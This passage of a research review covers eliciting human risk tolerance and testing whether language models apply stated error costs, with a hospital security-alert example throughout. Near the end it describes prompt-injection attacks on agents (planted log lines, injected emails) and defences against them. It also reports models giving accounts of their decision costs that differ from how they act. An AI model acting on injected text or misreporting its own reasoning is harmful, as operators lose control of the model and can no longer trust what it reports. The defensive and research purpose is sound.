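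The meta-analysis supports Clatterbuck and colleagues' recommendation of self-ratings, which were more stable than lotteries and more consistent with one another. But self-ratings hardly correlated with reports of risky behaviour, the other source they recommend, so the two may imply different settings for the same user. They leave open which should take priority, and suggest that it depends on the system's role. Operators face a further difficulty because a security manager who answers "3 out of 10" is describing their own risk tolerance, while the medication server needs a threshold that reflects the hospital's.

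### Preferences formed by the question

Two questions about the same pair of bets can get opposite answers from one person within an hour. Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971), in *Reversals of preference between bids and choices in gambling decisions*, offered 173 students pairs of imaginary bets like this one:

- a 99 percent chance of winning $4 and a 1 percent chance of losing $1, worth $3.95 on average
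- a 33 percent chance of winning $16 and a 67 percent chance of losing $2, worth $3.94 on average

The students first chose the bet they would rather play from each pair, and later named the lowest price at which they would sell each bet. Of these students, 127 put a higher price on the unlikely large win every time they had chosen the likely small one. Lichtenstein and Slovic attribute this preference reversal to the way people set prices. People start from the amount to be won and adjust it downwards, so a large prize leads to a higher price. When they choose between bets, they have no such starting point and give more weight to the probabilities.

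Carelessness does not seem to be the cause. In another experiment, 14 students received lengthy individual instructions, saw their earlier answers before giving final ones, and played the bets for money on a roulette wheel. In 32 percent of cases they still chose the bet more likely to win but priced the long shot higher. They did the opposite in 5 percent.

Slovic's *The Construction of Preference* describes the view, drawn from such experiments, that people often construct a preference while answering instead of reporting one they already had. If hospital managers behave like these students, the form of the policy could change its content. A manager might give most weight to the size of a rare breach when pricing a missed attack for the table of costs, but to the likelihood of a small interruption when choosing between two rules. The same manager could then write a utility function that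 isolates a server and a rule that leaves it connected.

Some economists reply that the preferences are stable and the questions measure them badly. Berg, Dickhaut and Rietz, in *Preference Reversals*, reanalysed earlier experiments and found that when payments rewarded truthful answers, people's prices agreed more closely with their choices. Stable preferences plus random error were then enough to explain the data. Johnson, Baillon and colleagues (2021), in *Prince*, changed the procedure. Each of their 80 students drew a sealed envelope containing one real choice and, before opening it, wrote instructions for what the experimenter should hand over. With bets much like those of 1971, 11 percent of the students reversed in the classic direction and 7 percent in the other, a difference that chance could easily produce.

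This is good evidence that clumsy questions cause much of the inconsistency, though it rests on one pair of bets and doesn't show which part of the procedure matters. The method also did not remove every oddity. Students who owned a mug wanted €4.99 on average to give it up, while students who could take either the mug or money valued it at €3.19. A hospital that is used to unbroken medication orders may likewise value ten minutes of service more when losing them than when gaining them.

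Someone writing a policy can adapt the envelope method by asking the operator for instructions about concrete cases that may really occur. For example, they can ask "If an alert at 30 percent comes from the payroll server tonight, what should the responder do?" instead of "How bad would a breach be, from 1 to 10?"

### Risk appetite statements in use

Boards seldom assign explicit values to outcomes. If they state their risk preferences at all, they do so in a risk appetite statement. *Rising Risk Complexity Outpaces Organizations' Strategic Readiness* (AICPA & CIMA, 2026) reports a survey of 331 senior executives and board-level leaders, of whom only 29 percent had formally set out a risk appetite as part of strategic planning. The published findings don't show how many of those statements ever changed a decision.

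In *Risk Appetite*, Leeds Teaching Hospitals NHS Trust (2026), a group of English hospitals, rates its appetite for 24 categories of risk on a scale of "averse", "minimal", "cautious", "open" and "eager". Only one of the 24 statements contains figures: fewer than ten days' operating cash triggers closer management, and the trust keeps at least £3 million in cash. Its appetite is "cautious" for information security and business continuity, and "minimal" for patient safety, which means it prefers safe options with little inherent risk.

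Suppose the medication server's alert arrives at such a trust. Isolating the server threatens continuity, leaving it connected threatens information security, and both threaten patients. The trust also refuses operational risks that could directly affect the safe delivery of patient services, which here rules out both actions. Staff must escalate risks that fall outside the appetite, so they can still act on the statement, but an automated responder could not take a threshold from it.

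"Low appetite for disruption" doesn't fix a threshold either, because it concerns only one of the two errors. Suppose an engineer reads it as an order to double the penalty for a needless isolation from 50 to 100. With the penalty for a missed attack still at 50, the threshold rises from 0.5 to 0.67. If the board also has a low appetite for breaches, the engineer doubles the penalty for a missed attack too, and the threshold returns to 0.5. The word "disruption" is also ambiguous, because a successful attack would disrupt the wards too, perhaps for weeks, and on that reading the phrase favours isolation.

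Some organisations turn the adjectives into scores. NHS bodies commonly rate a risk's severity and likelihood from 1 to 5 each and multiply the two. In its *Board Assurance Framework (BAF) 2025 2026 and risk appetite review* (2025), SHSC, a mental health trust in Sheffield, states a "low (minimal)" appetite for the risk of failing its regulator's standards. That appetite calls for a target score between 1 and 3, but the trust set a target of 4. The target combines a severity of 4 with the minimum likelihood of 1, so the trust could lower it only by making the failure less severe.

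National bodies also set risk targets above their stated appetite. NHS England's *Risk management* records that in December 2025 three of its strategic risks had target scores of 20, well above its appetite. According to HTN's *NHSE board places cyber at higher risk* (2026), its target for cyber risk is 16 by 2030, which will still be "above appetite" because of persistent threats and uneven preparation across the health service. These targets may honestly reflect what the organisation can achieve, but a responder that treated the stated appetite as a hard limit would reject almost every option.

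### Verbal probabilities and risk matrices

Words for probability cause similar trouble. In 1951 American intelligence analysts wrote that an attack on Yugoslavia was a "serious possibility". Sherman Kent, one of the analysts, later asked the colleagues who had agreed on this phrase what odds they had meant, and their answers ranged from 20 to 80 percent. In 2009 David Budescu, Stephen Broomell and Han-Hui Por tested how people interpret sentences from the UN climate panel's reports, in which "very likely" means a probability above 90 percent. Readers typically took it to mean much less, even when they had the panel's definitions in front of them. Printing the numerical range beside the word brought their estimates closer to the panel's meaning. A hospital rule that uses "likely" should therefore give the number too.

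Many organisations combine such words in a risk matrix, a grid with likelihood on one side and severity on the other. In *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (2008), Louis Anthony Cox proved that these grids can give a higher rating to the smaller of two risks. In a two-by-two grid, for example, probability and loss might each run from 0 to 1 and count as "high" above 0.5. A risk is "medium" if one is high and "low" if neither is. If likelier harms are milder, so that probability and loss always add up to 0.75, every "medium" risk has a smaller expected loss (probability times loss) than every "low" one.

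| Risk | Probability | Loss | Average loss | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequent, mild | 0.65 | 0.10 | 0.065 | Medium |
| Less frequent, more serious | 0.375 | 0.375 | 0.141 | Low |

The "low" risk has more than twice the average loss of the "medium" one. In general, a risk with loss L has an average loss of L × (0.75 − L), which is at least 0.125 when L is between 0.25 and 0.5 and smaller otherwise. That range contains exactly the cases in which neither probability nor loss is high, so every risk rated "low" has a larger average loss than every risk rated "medium", and a manager would do better by ranking them at random.

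Security risks often have this pattern, with many minor false alarms and a few serious breaches. A finer grid reduces the errors but still gives every risk in the same cell the same rating. Even a perfect ranking of risks would not determine how to respond to a particular alert, because that depends on the downsides of each response.

### Criteria that change during grading

In the studies covered so far, people answered questions about cases described in advance. Shankar and colleagues (2024), in *Who Validates the Validators?*, watched people set rules while looking at real output. They asked nine practitioners who had built language-model software to write automatic checks on the output of a model that picked out well-known names from 100 tweets. A tool called EvalGen suggested criteria, the participants marked individual outputs as good or bad, and the tool looked for checks that matched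 their marks.

Five of the nine participants wanted new criteria after seeing kinds of failure they had not expected, and the same five reinterpreted criteria they already had. Two had required every extracted name to be a proper noun, then decided after seeing more outputs that it was enough for most of them to be. "I think it's hard to know until you see it," one participant said. Shankar and colleagues call this "criteria drift". Participants needed criteria to grade the outputs, but they also had to grade some to find out what their criteria were.

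Participants could also use the same words to mean different things. Everyone wanted no hashtags in the results, but one participant meant that the model should ignore "#Nike" altogether, and another meant that it should list Nike without the symbol. The tool gave both the same check, which only looked for the symbol. The hospital's managers could similarly agree on "never interrupt medication orders" but disagree about whether switching to paper forms counts as an interruption.

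The evidence is limited because only nine people took part, for at most forty minutes, and their criteria might have settled with more time. Shankar and colleagues doubt this, because the participants were adapting their standards to the model's behaviour, and a new model would behave differently. *Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs* (2024) found that both experts and lay users changed their criteria, but questions whether the changes reflect better judgement. Seeing concrete outputs may have narrowed people's attention, so that they fitted their criteria to those examples. *Who's Keeping Score?* (2026), which describes a tool for building scoring rules from cases, adds that people must not only find good criteria but also make the rules fit together and cover every input. The rules grow more complex as the cases become more varied.

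Zhang, Wang and Chen (2025), in *Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation*, had 63 researchers rate the same research idea twice, typically about three weeks apart, among other ideas generated by AI. The reliability of the overall ratings was 0.59. The average rose by 0.44 points out of 10, which could be chance, so most of the instability came from individual ratings moving in both directions. One person's rating would have to change by about 4.4 points before anyone could be confident that their view had changed. The weights the researchers gave to originality, clarity and other qualities stayed stable, although they could not add to the fixed list of qualities. Zhang and colleagues also tuned a system to the first ratings, but its apparent improvement disappeared once they corrected for the change in ratings of the repeated idea.

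### Writing a policy under these conditions

A hospital can probably list in advance most of what matters in an alert, such as the drug round and the patient records, and rely on that list for a while. It should have less confidence in a threshold that one manager chose on one afternoon. Asking several managers separately would average out some of the noise and reveal where they use the same word for different risk tolerances.

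Replaying last year's alerts lets managers revise the rules before an attack forces them to. The hospital can write the rules from half of the alerts and test them on the other half, to avoid fitting them too closely to particular cases. But last year's alerts will include few serious attacks, so someone has to invent some. Managers' judgments about the invented attacks will have the same weaknesses as their answers to other hypothetical questions.

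Asking for the same preference in two ways shows how firm it is. Suppose a manager would accept nine needless isolations of the payroll server to stop one real attack, which implies isolating it once the probability of an attack reaches 10 percent. On a price list, the same manager starts isolating the server only at 60 percent. Both answers still imply that the responder should isolate the server at 70 percent and leave it connected at 5 percent. Until the manager reconciles them, only alerts between 10 and 60 percent need to go to a person, and each of those decisions gives the manager another real case to learn from.

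## Whether language models follow a stated tolerance for risk

Once the hospital's managers agree on their error costs, the easiest way to give them to a language model is to write them into its prompt, the text it receives before it acts. The hospital could write "A needless isolation costs 50, a missed attack costs 50 and paging the duty manager costs 5", or "Be cautious with clinical systems". Researchers have tested both kinds of instruction, mostly on questions about medicine and money.

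### The same questions with different penalties

Wu, Tam and colleagues (2025), in *Answer, Refuse, or Guess?*, gave six models multiple-choice questions and changed only the scoring. A right answer earned a reward, a wrong answer a penalty, and a refusal zero. If the reward is 1 and the penalty is 8, the model should answer only when it is more than 8/9 (about 89 percent) sure. If the reward is 8 and the penalty is 1, the model should always answer, because even a blind guess among four options gains 1.25 points on average.

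In the most extreme setting, a right answer earned nothing and a wrong one lost a point, so refusing was always best. On graduate-level science questions, the models refused only 6 to 42 percent of the time. When the researchers offered the same scores as a gamble, with four options but no question, the models refused 93 to 99 percent of the time. They could apparently weigh a gain against a loss, but often failed to do so when they also had to answer a question and judge how sure they were. In one reply, with a reward of 1 and a penalty of 8, a model put its confidence at 95 percent and decided that the possible loss outweighed the possible gain, even though answering at that confidence gains an average of 0.55 points (0.95 − 0.05 × 8).

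Using separate prompts for the answer, the confidence and the decision helped when the penalty was high. On the science questions with a penalty of 8, the average score rose from −3.47 to −1.31, on a scale where 1 means every answer is right. Listing the same steps inside a single prompt barely changed the score. Even −1.31 is poor, because refusing every question would have scored zero.

These early results come from older models, such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so the percentages are a weak guide to current models. A security assistant also faces the difficulty they point to, because it has to read the logs, estimate the chance of an attack and apply the hospital's costs all at once.

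### Inferring error costs from choices

Even when a prompt doesn't say how bad each kind of error would be, the model's choices imply how heavily it weighs them. But as with the patient who declined the surgical test, a choice alone can't show whether beliefs or preferences explain it. Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?*, therefore collect the model's belief as well as its choice, and work out which weighting of errors would best explain both.

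The researchers tested GPT-5 with high and with minimal reasoning, DeepSeek-R1 and Llama 4 Scout on short descriptions of patients who might have heart disease, diabetes or one of two childhood conditions. In one conversation, the model gave the probability that the patient had the condition. In another, it diagnosed the condition, ruled it out or deferred the decision. Deferring corresponds to escalating in the hospital example.

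The inference assumes that a model usually picks the action with the lowest average cost but sometimes picks another, and does so less often the worse the other action is. If L(a) is the average cost of action a at the model's stated belief, the chance of choosing a is

e^(−L(a)) / (sum of e^(−L) over all three actions)

Suppose the penalties are 2 for a needless isolation, 6 for a missed attack and 1 for escalating. At a believed attack probability of 0.3, the average penalties are 1.4 for isolating, 1.8 for leaving the server connected and 1 for escalating. The formula assigns these actions probabilities of 32, 21 and 47 percent. The researchers run the calculation in reverse, searching for the three penalties that make the model's actual choices most probable. Only the ratios between the penalties describe the model's preferences, because multiplying all three by ten would leave the best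 action unchanged and only raise the probability that the formula assigns to it.

Yamin and colleagues also asked each model what costs it would use, once for the condition in general and once for a particular patient. They then counted how often each set of costs, combined with the model's beliefs, implied the decision the model had made.

| Model | Costs it reported, in general | Costs it reported, for the patient | Costs inferred from its choices |
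|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, high reasoning | 58% | 58% | 75% |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 24% | 28% | 82% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 55% | 60% | 61% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 41% | 32% | 73% |

The reported costs matched 24 to 60 percent of decisions, and the inferred ones matched 61 to 82 percent. The comparison favours the inferred costs, because the researchers fitted them to the same decisions. The two were almost level for Llama, but the gap for the other three models is large enough to matter. All four models tended to exaggerate how much worse they considered a missed disease than a false alarm. If a hospital asks its assistant how it weighs a missed attack against a needless isolation, the assistant may confidently describe a policy different from the one it follows.

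### How far a prompt moves the costs

The next step was to put target costs in the prompt and infer each model's costs again. The inferred costs usually moved towards the target, though some stopped well short and others went past it. A minority moved the wrong way, more often for the ratio between the two errors than for the cost of deferring. GPT-5 with high reasoning landed near the target most often. GPT-5 with minimal reasoning was the most likely to fall short, Llama to overshoot, and DeepSeek to move the wrong way.

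The standard for "near the target" was generous. A model met it by moving between 80 and 120 percent of the distance, on a logarithmic scale, from its starting ratio between the weights of the two errors to the requested ratio. Suppose a model starts out treating both errors as equally bad, and the hospital wants a missed attack to count eight times as much. Any ratio from about 5.3 to 12.1 would pass. The hospital would have asked for an action threshold of 0.11, and a passing model could use any threshold from 0.08 to 0.16.

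Yamin and colleagues checked whether such shortfalls explained the results of prompting. They predicted how much each prompt would reduce the cost of the model's errors if the model fully adopted the target costs, and these predictions correlated with the actual reductions at 0.56. When they used the costs the model had adopted instead, the correlation rose to 0.91. The models therefore behaved fairly predictably, but often according to costs that differed from the target costs.

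Giving the models an accurate probability also made them decide far more often in some of the medical settings, where they had deferred almost every time without one. They behaved as if deferring now carried a larger penalty, although the prompt mentioned no penalties. The wording of the question may explain part of this. The researchers asked whether the model could make a decision and counted "no" as a deferral, but a model might say no because it is unsure, without weighing the consequences of deferring. Either way, a hospital that adds the detector's 70 percent to its assistant's prompt could change how often the assistant pages the duty manager.

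Including the model's own earlier estimate in the prompt also had a benefit, since a single set of costs then explained 85 to 100 percent of its decisions.

All of this assumes that the model acts on the belief it states. Adding random noise that shifted the beliefs by about 10 percent changed the inferred ratios by at most 2.5 percent, so imprecise reporting would do little harm. A model that changes its estimate when it makes a decision would be a bigger problem.

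### Beliefs that move with the stakes

Three of the same researchers tested for this in October 2026. In *Training Language Models to Be Coherent Decision-Makers*, Yamin, Fernandes and colleagues (2026) first asked six small models for a probability based on the evidence alone, repeating the question five times and averaging the answers. Then they gave the same evidence in a new conversation, added costs, and asked for a probability and an action together. Adding costs should not have changed the probability, because the evidence was the same.

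In one case, a 27-year-old student had passed none of the first-year courses. Offering academic support to a student who would have stayed anyway cost 100, and failing to support one who dropped out cost 1,000, so support was worthwhile if the probability of dropping out was above 0.09. The researchers took 200 such cases from finance, medicine, education and other fields. They combined each case with five pairs of costs, which gave thresholds from 0.09 to 0.91, and eight wordings, which presented the choice as an insurance purchase, a bet, a trade and so on. They tried each combination twice, for a total of 16,000 prompts.

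When the models answered without writing out their reasoning, between a quarter and a half of their decisions contradicted the probability they gave in the same reply. Larger models did hardly any better. Writing out the reasoning first cut the error rate to between 5 and 8 percent for three of the models, but the others still went wrong on 15 to 50 percent of items.

Adding costs also shifted the models' stated probabilities, by 16 to 24 percentage points in replies without reasoning and by 10 to 27 points in replies with it, after allowing for ordinary variation between answers. If a model raises its estimate of an attack because a breach would be terrible, and then applies a high cost for a missed attack, it counts the same harm twice. An operator who sees only the final action could mistake this double counting for an unusually cautious attitude to risk.

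In another test, the researchers replaced one or both costs with an irrelevant sentence of the same length, such as one about how many minutes the intervention takes. The models had to report which costs were missing, if any. When they answered without reasoning, they were right on 11 to 43 percent of items. Always answering "nothing is missing" would have scored 50 percent, because half of the items were complete. If a policy states the cost of a needless isolation but omits the cost of a missed attack, models like these could easily overlook the omission and act on the policy as if it were complete.

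The six models were versions of Gemma 4 and Qwen3.5 with at most 12 billion parameters, small enough for a hospital to run on its own computers. A hospital that can't send patient data to an outside company might well choose one of them, but much stronger models are available.

### Separating bad estimates from bad choices

For more capable models, the best evidence here comes from Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing and Improving Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models*. They used problems in which the true probability was known, so they could divide each loss between a wrong belief and a wrong use of that belief. Regret is how much more the model's action costs on average than the best available action. Their formula is

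total regret = belief loss + optimisation residual

Belief loss is the regret the model would incur if it acted exactly as its stated belief implies. The optimisation residual is the difference between belief loss and the regret of the action the model actually takes.

In the earlier medication server example, if the threshold is 0.5, the true attack probability is 0.3 and escalating is not an option, the expected loss from isolating the server is 20 higher than from leaving it connected. Isolating it therefore has a regret of 20.

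| Stated belief | Action | Belief loss | Optimisation residual | Total regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | Isolate | 20 | 0 | 20 |
| 0.3 | Isolate | 0 | 20 | 20 |
| 0.6 | Leave connected | 20 | −20 | 0 |

In the last row, the model gives a bad estimate but then takes the right action, which can happen if it bases its decision on a different belief from the one it stated. A test that scored only actions would miss the bad estimate.

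Each problem showed the model a table of past cases with up to five yes-or-no features, then asked about a new case under nine different thresholds. With zero or one feature, GPT-5.5 on medium reasoning made no errors at any threshold, and neither did Gemini 3.1 Pro or Claude Sonnet 4.6 on high reasoning. These models could apply a stated tolerance for risk, but with three or five features some regret appeared, mostly because the probability was harder to work out and their estimates of it were inaccurate.

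GPT-5.5 did worse with reasoning switched off, even on the simple tables. Sun and colleagues then gave it the probability, so that it only had to apply the costs. It chose the best action reliably with medium reasoning, and 87 to 90 percent of the time without reasoning. An operator who turns reasoning off to get a faster or cheaper response may therefore lose some control over the threshold, even with the same model and instruction.

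These are the newest models in any of the experiments in this section, but stronger ones have appeared since, and those could probably compare two average costs without trouble. The tables don't show whether a model can estimate the probability of an attack from messy logs, or whether it will look for the hospital's costs in a long set of instructions if it hasn't just been shown them.

### Training models to apply stated costs

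In their October study, Yamin and colleagues also tried to fix the small models by fine-tuning, which adjusts a model's parameters using further examples. Each example paired the model's own earlier belief with the action that followed from it. The aim was to make the model's actions consistent with its beliefs, so a model with poor estimates would learn to act on them.

Training on short answers reduced every model's errors, and the improvement carried over to new subjects but less well to new wordings. A model that had never trained on bets or trades, for instance, might still fail when costs were presented that way. When a whole type of wording was left out of training, 16 to 43 percent of decisions contradicted the stated belief. Training on written-out calculations brought the error below 2 percent for three models on familiar wordings. On unfamiliar types of wording, however, three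 of the six models did worse than they had before training with only an instruction to reason step by step, so some of what they learned was evidently how to handle particular phrasings.

Training also taught the models to detect missing costs. The smallest Gemma correctly identified what was missing, if anything, on 85 percent of items, and the other five models did so on at least 93 percent. But models trained both to detect missing costs and to make the decision still misapplied the costs on 12 to 27 percent of items where none were missing. The researchers got better results by having one model check whether the costs were complete and pass only complete cases to a second model, which made the decision. This arrangement was the most accurate for five of the six models, handling 88 to 99 percent of all items correctly. In the hospital, the first model would send an incomplete policy back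 to its author instead of guessing.

Sun and colleagues used rewards to train an 8-billion-parameter model on hail forecasts, clinical notes and their own tables. Rewarding accurate beliefs improved the model's beliefs but often improved its decisions much less. Rewarding good decisions improved its decisions but left its stated beliefs almost as inaccurate as before. This makes such a system harder to check, because a model trained only on outcomes may isolate the right machines and still report a probability that has little to do with why it isolated them. Rewarding both improved both, and the gains held for thresholds that the model had not seen in training.

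### Default attitudes to risk

Most instructions leave part of the decision open, and the model's default risk tolerance determines that part. Two teams published studies of these defaults in July 2026.

Sun, Min and colleagues (2026), in *Some Large Language Models Exhibit Consistent Risk Attitudes*, gave six models and 100 people three tasks: flying a drone through uncertain wind, sorting emergency patients by urgency, and dividing money among investments. In each task, the model or person rated the danger from 0 to 100 and made a decision, which the researchers placed on a five-point scale from cautious to aggressive. The researchers compared decisions made at the same danger rating to separate tolerance for risk from failure to notice it.

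Five of the six models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, kept the same order from most to least cautious in all three tasks. The exception, Grok 4, was the most aggressive in the drone-piloting task and the most cautious in the other two. Excluding Grok 4 after seeing the results overstates the agreement, but chance is still a poor explanation. If the rankings were random, the probability that any five of the six models would keep the same order in all three tasks would be at most about 1 in 2,400.

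Models were much less consistent between tasks in how sharply they changed their decisions as the danger rose. A hospital could therefore learn from one task that a model tends to be more cautious than other models, and still not know at what probability the model would isolate a server. The drone results have a further weakness, because participants rated the danger after the flight, and a safe arrival may have lowered their ratings.

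The models also covered a narrower range than the people did. Sun and colleagues suggest that training pulls models towards an average of human attitudes. That may be true, but the narrower range is weak evidence for it, because a sample of six will usually cover a narrower range than a sample of a hundred.

Rong, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioural Signatures of Risk-Sensitive Decision-Making in Large Language Models*, had six models play thousands of hands of poker, first against copies of themselves and then against one another, with no instruction about how much risk to take. GPT-5.4 was the boldest and chose to enter about 45 percent of hands. Gemini 3.1 Pro was among those that entered around 20 percent. When the models played one another, GPT-5.4 became bolder and Gemini more cautious, while the other four played much as before.

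The researchers then raised the forced bets from 10 chips to 200 without giving the players more money, so every hand put a larger share of their chips at stake. Claude Sonnet 4.6 cut back the most: the share of hands it entered fell by nearly 5 percentage points with each of the three increases. GPT-5.4 mainly raised less often. Gemini hardly changed, and it also played much the same when it alone had fewer chips. Poker is an imperfect measure of risk attitude, because a good player's decision to enter a hand also depends on skill and the opponents' habits. Still, an operator should be wary of assuming that a model that is careful in ordinary conditions will become more careful when the stakes rise. Rong and colleagues note that steady behaviour may mean a model is insensitive to a change that should affect its play.

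Safety training can also change a model's default attitude to risk. In *How Ethical Should AI Be?*, Ouyang, Yun and Zheng (2024) fine-tuned a small open model, Mistral 7B, on examples of harmless, helpful and honest answers. The original model was mostly risk-neutral, but after training on all three qualities, 98 percent of its responses were risk-averse, and telling it to prefer risk did not easily reverse this. They also had the models predict from earnings-call transcripts whether each firm would invest more. Training on a single quality made the predictions more accurate, but the model trained on all three predicted almost no change for any firm, with an average score of 0.001 against 0.124 for the original.

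Mistral 7B dates from 2023, and its makers had given it little safety training, so the effect may be much smaller in a commercial model that has had many rounds of it. But the experiment shows how a model could acquire an attitude to risk that nobody chose. A responder trained to avoid harm might treat either isolating a server or leaving it connected as the harmful act, depending on which more closely resembled its training examples.

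### Risk tolerance described in words

Telling a model to be cautious or bold changes its answers. In *Investor risk profiles of large language models*, Cho, Bae and Kim (2026) gave three models a questionnaire that the broker Charles Schwab uses to classify its clients, and repeated it 100 times for each profile. Higher scores mean more willingness to take risks.

| Profile in the prompt | GPT-4o | Gemini 1.5 Pro | Llama 3.1 |
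|---|---|---|---|
| None, just "an individual investor" | 24.7 | 20.0 | 19.7 |
| Risk-averse | 11.4 | 9.7 | 9.0 |
| Risk-neutral | 21.7 | 17.9 | 21.8 |
| Risk-seeking | 39.0 | 34.0 | 38.5 |

The three models interpreted the words similarly but drew different inferences from them. GPT-4o gave a risk-seeking investor a longer time horizon than a risk-averse one, while Gemini gave the risk-seeking investor a much shorter one. Facts about the investor also had the effect of instructions. When the prompt left out risk, Gemini's score was 31 for someone of above-average wealth and 8 for someone of below-average wealth. A hospital that describes itself to its assistant as "a large, well-funded trust" may be unintentionally setting a risk tolerance.

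A questionnaire is an easy test, because the model only has to recognise which answer sounds cautious. *AlphaAgents* (Zhao, Garber and colleagues at the investment firm BlackRock, 2025) set a harder one by having agents built on GPT-4o analyse real shares. For one company, the same agent advised selling when its instructions described a risk-averse investor and buying when they described a risk-neutral one. A risk-seeking profile, however, produced nearly the same advice as the risk-neutral one, although GPT-4o could tell all three profiles apart on Schwab's form. The researchers dropped the risk-seeking profile.

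Medical triage provides a similar test. In the Moment, a programme of the US defence research agency DARPA, studies how automated decisions in emergencies can follow the values of a chosen human decision-maker when experts disagree. For *Language Models are Alignable Decision-Makers*, Hu, Ray and colleagues (2024) wrote 62 triage scenarios about six traits, such as fairness and sticking to protocol. Eight concerned risk aversion. Each answer showed a high or low level of the trait, and the prompt described the level the model should follow.

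With Llama 2 13B, the best of the four models, describing the desired level of a trait in the prompt raised the share of correct choices across all traits from about 50 percent to between 76 and 80 percent. The researchers then asked for five answers with the desired level in the prompt and five with its opposite, and subtracted the second set of votes from the first, which raised the share to between 83 and 86 percent. Risk aversion was one of the two hardest traits to steer, but it was tested on only eight scenarios, so each one changes the result by 12.5 points. The models are also old and small.

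None of these studies could check whether a model was as cautious as its operator intended. Each compared one description with another, or a high level of a trait with a low one, and counted a model as passing if its behavior moved in the right direction. The instruction "Be cautious with clinical systems" might raise the threshold for isolating the medication server from 0.5 to 0.6 or to 0.95, and either change would count as a success.

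### Prompting and training compared

Testing whether a language model adjusts its risk-taking by the right amount, as well as in the right direction, requires a target. Wang, Li and Chen (2025), in *Risk Profiling and Modulation for LLMs*, used six utility functions as targets, ranging from strongly risk-averse to risk-seeking. They used each function to choose between the lotteries in thousands of pairs, then measured how often a model made the same choices as the function on new pairs. They tested six models, each with 7 or 8 billion parameters.

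In this study, plain descriptions of risk tolerance also worked on a questionnaire. A cautious prompt lowered one model's score from 23 to 16, and an aggressive prompt raised it to 45. But the model's accuracy did not improve when the researchers put examples of the target's choices in the prompt, even as many as 40, and left it to infer the pattern.

Fine-tuning on the same kind of choices worked much better. The more effective method, direct preference optimisation, shows the model both answers to each question and makes the target's answer more likely relative to the other. Models trained this way matched the target's choices on about 85 to 98 percent of new pairs of lotteries. The target's choices included some randomness, so a perfect copy would have scored between 94 and nearly 100 percent. When choosing among four lotteries instead of two, the trained models still scored 71 to 94 percent.

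On a questionnaire about five areas of life, the model that had learned to seek risk from financial gambles became more willing to take risks with money but changed little on health, ethics or recreation. A hospital that trained its responder on such gambles could not expect it to apply the same attitude to risk to drug rounds. The hospital would need training examples about servers and wards, and someone would have to decide the right action in each.

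The comparison is also uneven, because Wang and colleagues gave the prompted models examples and left them to work out the rule, whereas a hospital that knows its costs can state them. Stated costs moved GPT-5 most of the way to the target fairly often, and the strongest models in the table experiments applied them perfectly when the probability was easy to find. Prompts are also much easier to change. If managers revise the tolerance, they can edit a sentence the same day, whereas a trained model needs new examples and another round of tests. Training is more attractive for a small model with a stable task. It also sets the behavior that any later prompt has to change, and the Mistral experiment suggests that this can be difficult.

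If the hospital states its costs as numbers, it can avoid much of the problem by using one line of ordinary code to compare the probability of an attack with a threshold. The code will apply the same threshold every time. The language model then only has to estimate the probability, in a conversation that doesn't mention the costs, so they can't influence the estimate. Any remaining error lies in the estimate, which the hospital can check against past alerts. The method doesn't help with "Be cautious with clinical systems", because the code needs a number and somebody at the hospital has to choose it.

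## Agents under rules that depend on context

The hospital can automate the decision to isolate a server with a line of code that compares a probability with a threshold. An agent that investigates the alert first might take dozens of other actions, such as reading logs, opening accounts, deleting files and messaging staff. The hospital can't work out how harmful an error would be for each action, so it will probably start with a list of what the agent is allowed to do.

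### Why a fixed list of permissions fails

Suppose a technician asks the agent to free some space on the test machine, and the agent deletes a folder of old logs. Later, another technician asks it to find out how an attacker got into the medication server. The agent runs short of space there and again deletes a folder of old logs. The same command that tidied the test machine now destroys evidence. A list of permitted and forbidden commands would either allow both deletions or block both. Separate lists for the two machines would not help for long, because next week somebody may want old logs cleared from the medication server too.

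Tsai and Bagdasarian (2025), in *Contextual Agent Security*, trace the problem to the range of tasks an agent may be given. A conventional program has few purposes, so a person can write down in advance what it may do. Someone writing permissions for a general-purpose agent cannot foresee every task users might give it, so the permissions will block useful actions in some tasks and allow harmful ones in others. Asking the user to confirm each action is also unreliable, because people who see many requests tire of them and approve too much.

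### Permission as a relation between action and context

Siu, He and colleagues (2026), in *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security*, turn this observation into a definition. In their account, security is a relation between an action and its "execution context", which they write as

C = (p, Tr, M, E, S, G)

Here p is the user's request, Tr is the record of the agent's actions and their results so far, M is its memory, and E is the state of the systems around it. S is the set of sources whose identity the system has confirmed, such as a logged-in technician, and G records which sources may access which others. An action is secure when it meets four conditions:

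- Task alignment: the agent may pursue the user's request, and its actions so far have served that request.
- Action alignment: this particular action serves the request too.
- Source authorization: the instructions behind the action came from confirmed sources, or the action serves the request anyway.
- Data isolation: every source of the information in the action has permission to send it to its destination.

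Deleting logs on the test machine meets all four criteria. During the investigation, the same deletion fails action alignment because it works against what the technician asked for.

The exception in the third condition lets an agent follow a recipe on a website when the user has asked it to. But the second condition already requires every action to serve the request, so the exception always applies and the third condition never rules anything out. In one of Siu and colleagues' examples, a cooking assistant orders ingredients, and text on the recipe page specifies which of the user's payment methods to use. They count this as a violation, but their formula would allow it because the purchase serves the request. A hospital needs the stricter reading, because otherwise an attacker could choose which administrator account the agent uses by planting a line in a log file.

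The definition also relies on functions that nobody can compute exactly, such as one that identifies which piece of text caused an action. Siu and colleagues offer these functions as a standard for judging real defences. None of the definition's four conditions accounts for the probability of an error or the harm it would do. If a logged-in technician asks the agent to isolate the medication server because of an alert with a 5 percent chance of being correct, isolating it can meet all four. The conditions establish that an action belongs to the task, but the operator still needs to weigh the harm from each kind of error to decide whether the action is worth taking.

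### A policy for each task

Tsai and Bagdasarian's system, Conseca, writes a new policy for every request. The agent's developer first decides which information to trust, meaning information that an attacker is unlikely to control. In the prototype, trusted information includes the date, the user's name, email addresses, and file and folder names. It excludes the contents of emails, because anyone can send an email containing a prompt injection, which is text written to make a language model follow an attacker's instructions.

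When a request arrives, a language model receives it along with the trusted information, the documentation for the agent's tools and some example policies. The model writes a rule for each tool and gives a reason in plain language. It never reads the emails themselves, so an attacker can't use one to change the policy.

The agent then works as usual, except that ordinary code checks each proposed action against the policy before the action runs. If a rule forbids the action, the code blocks it and returns the written reason, so the agent can try something else.

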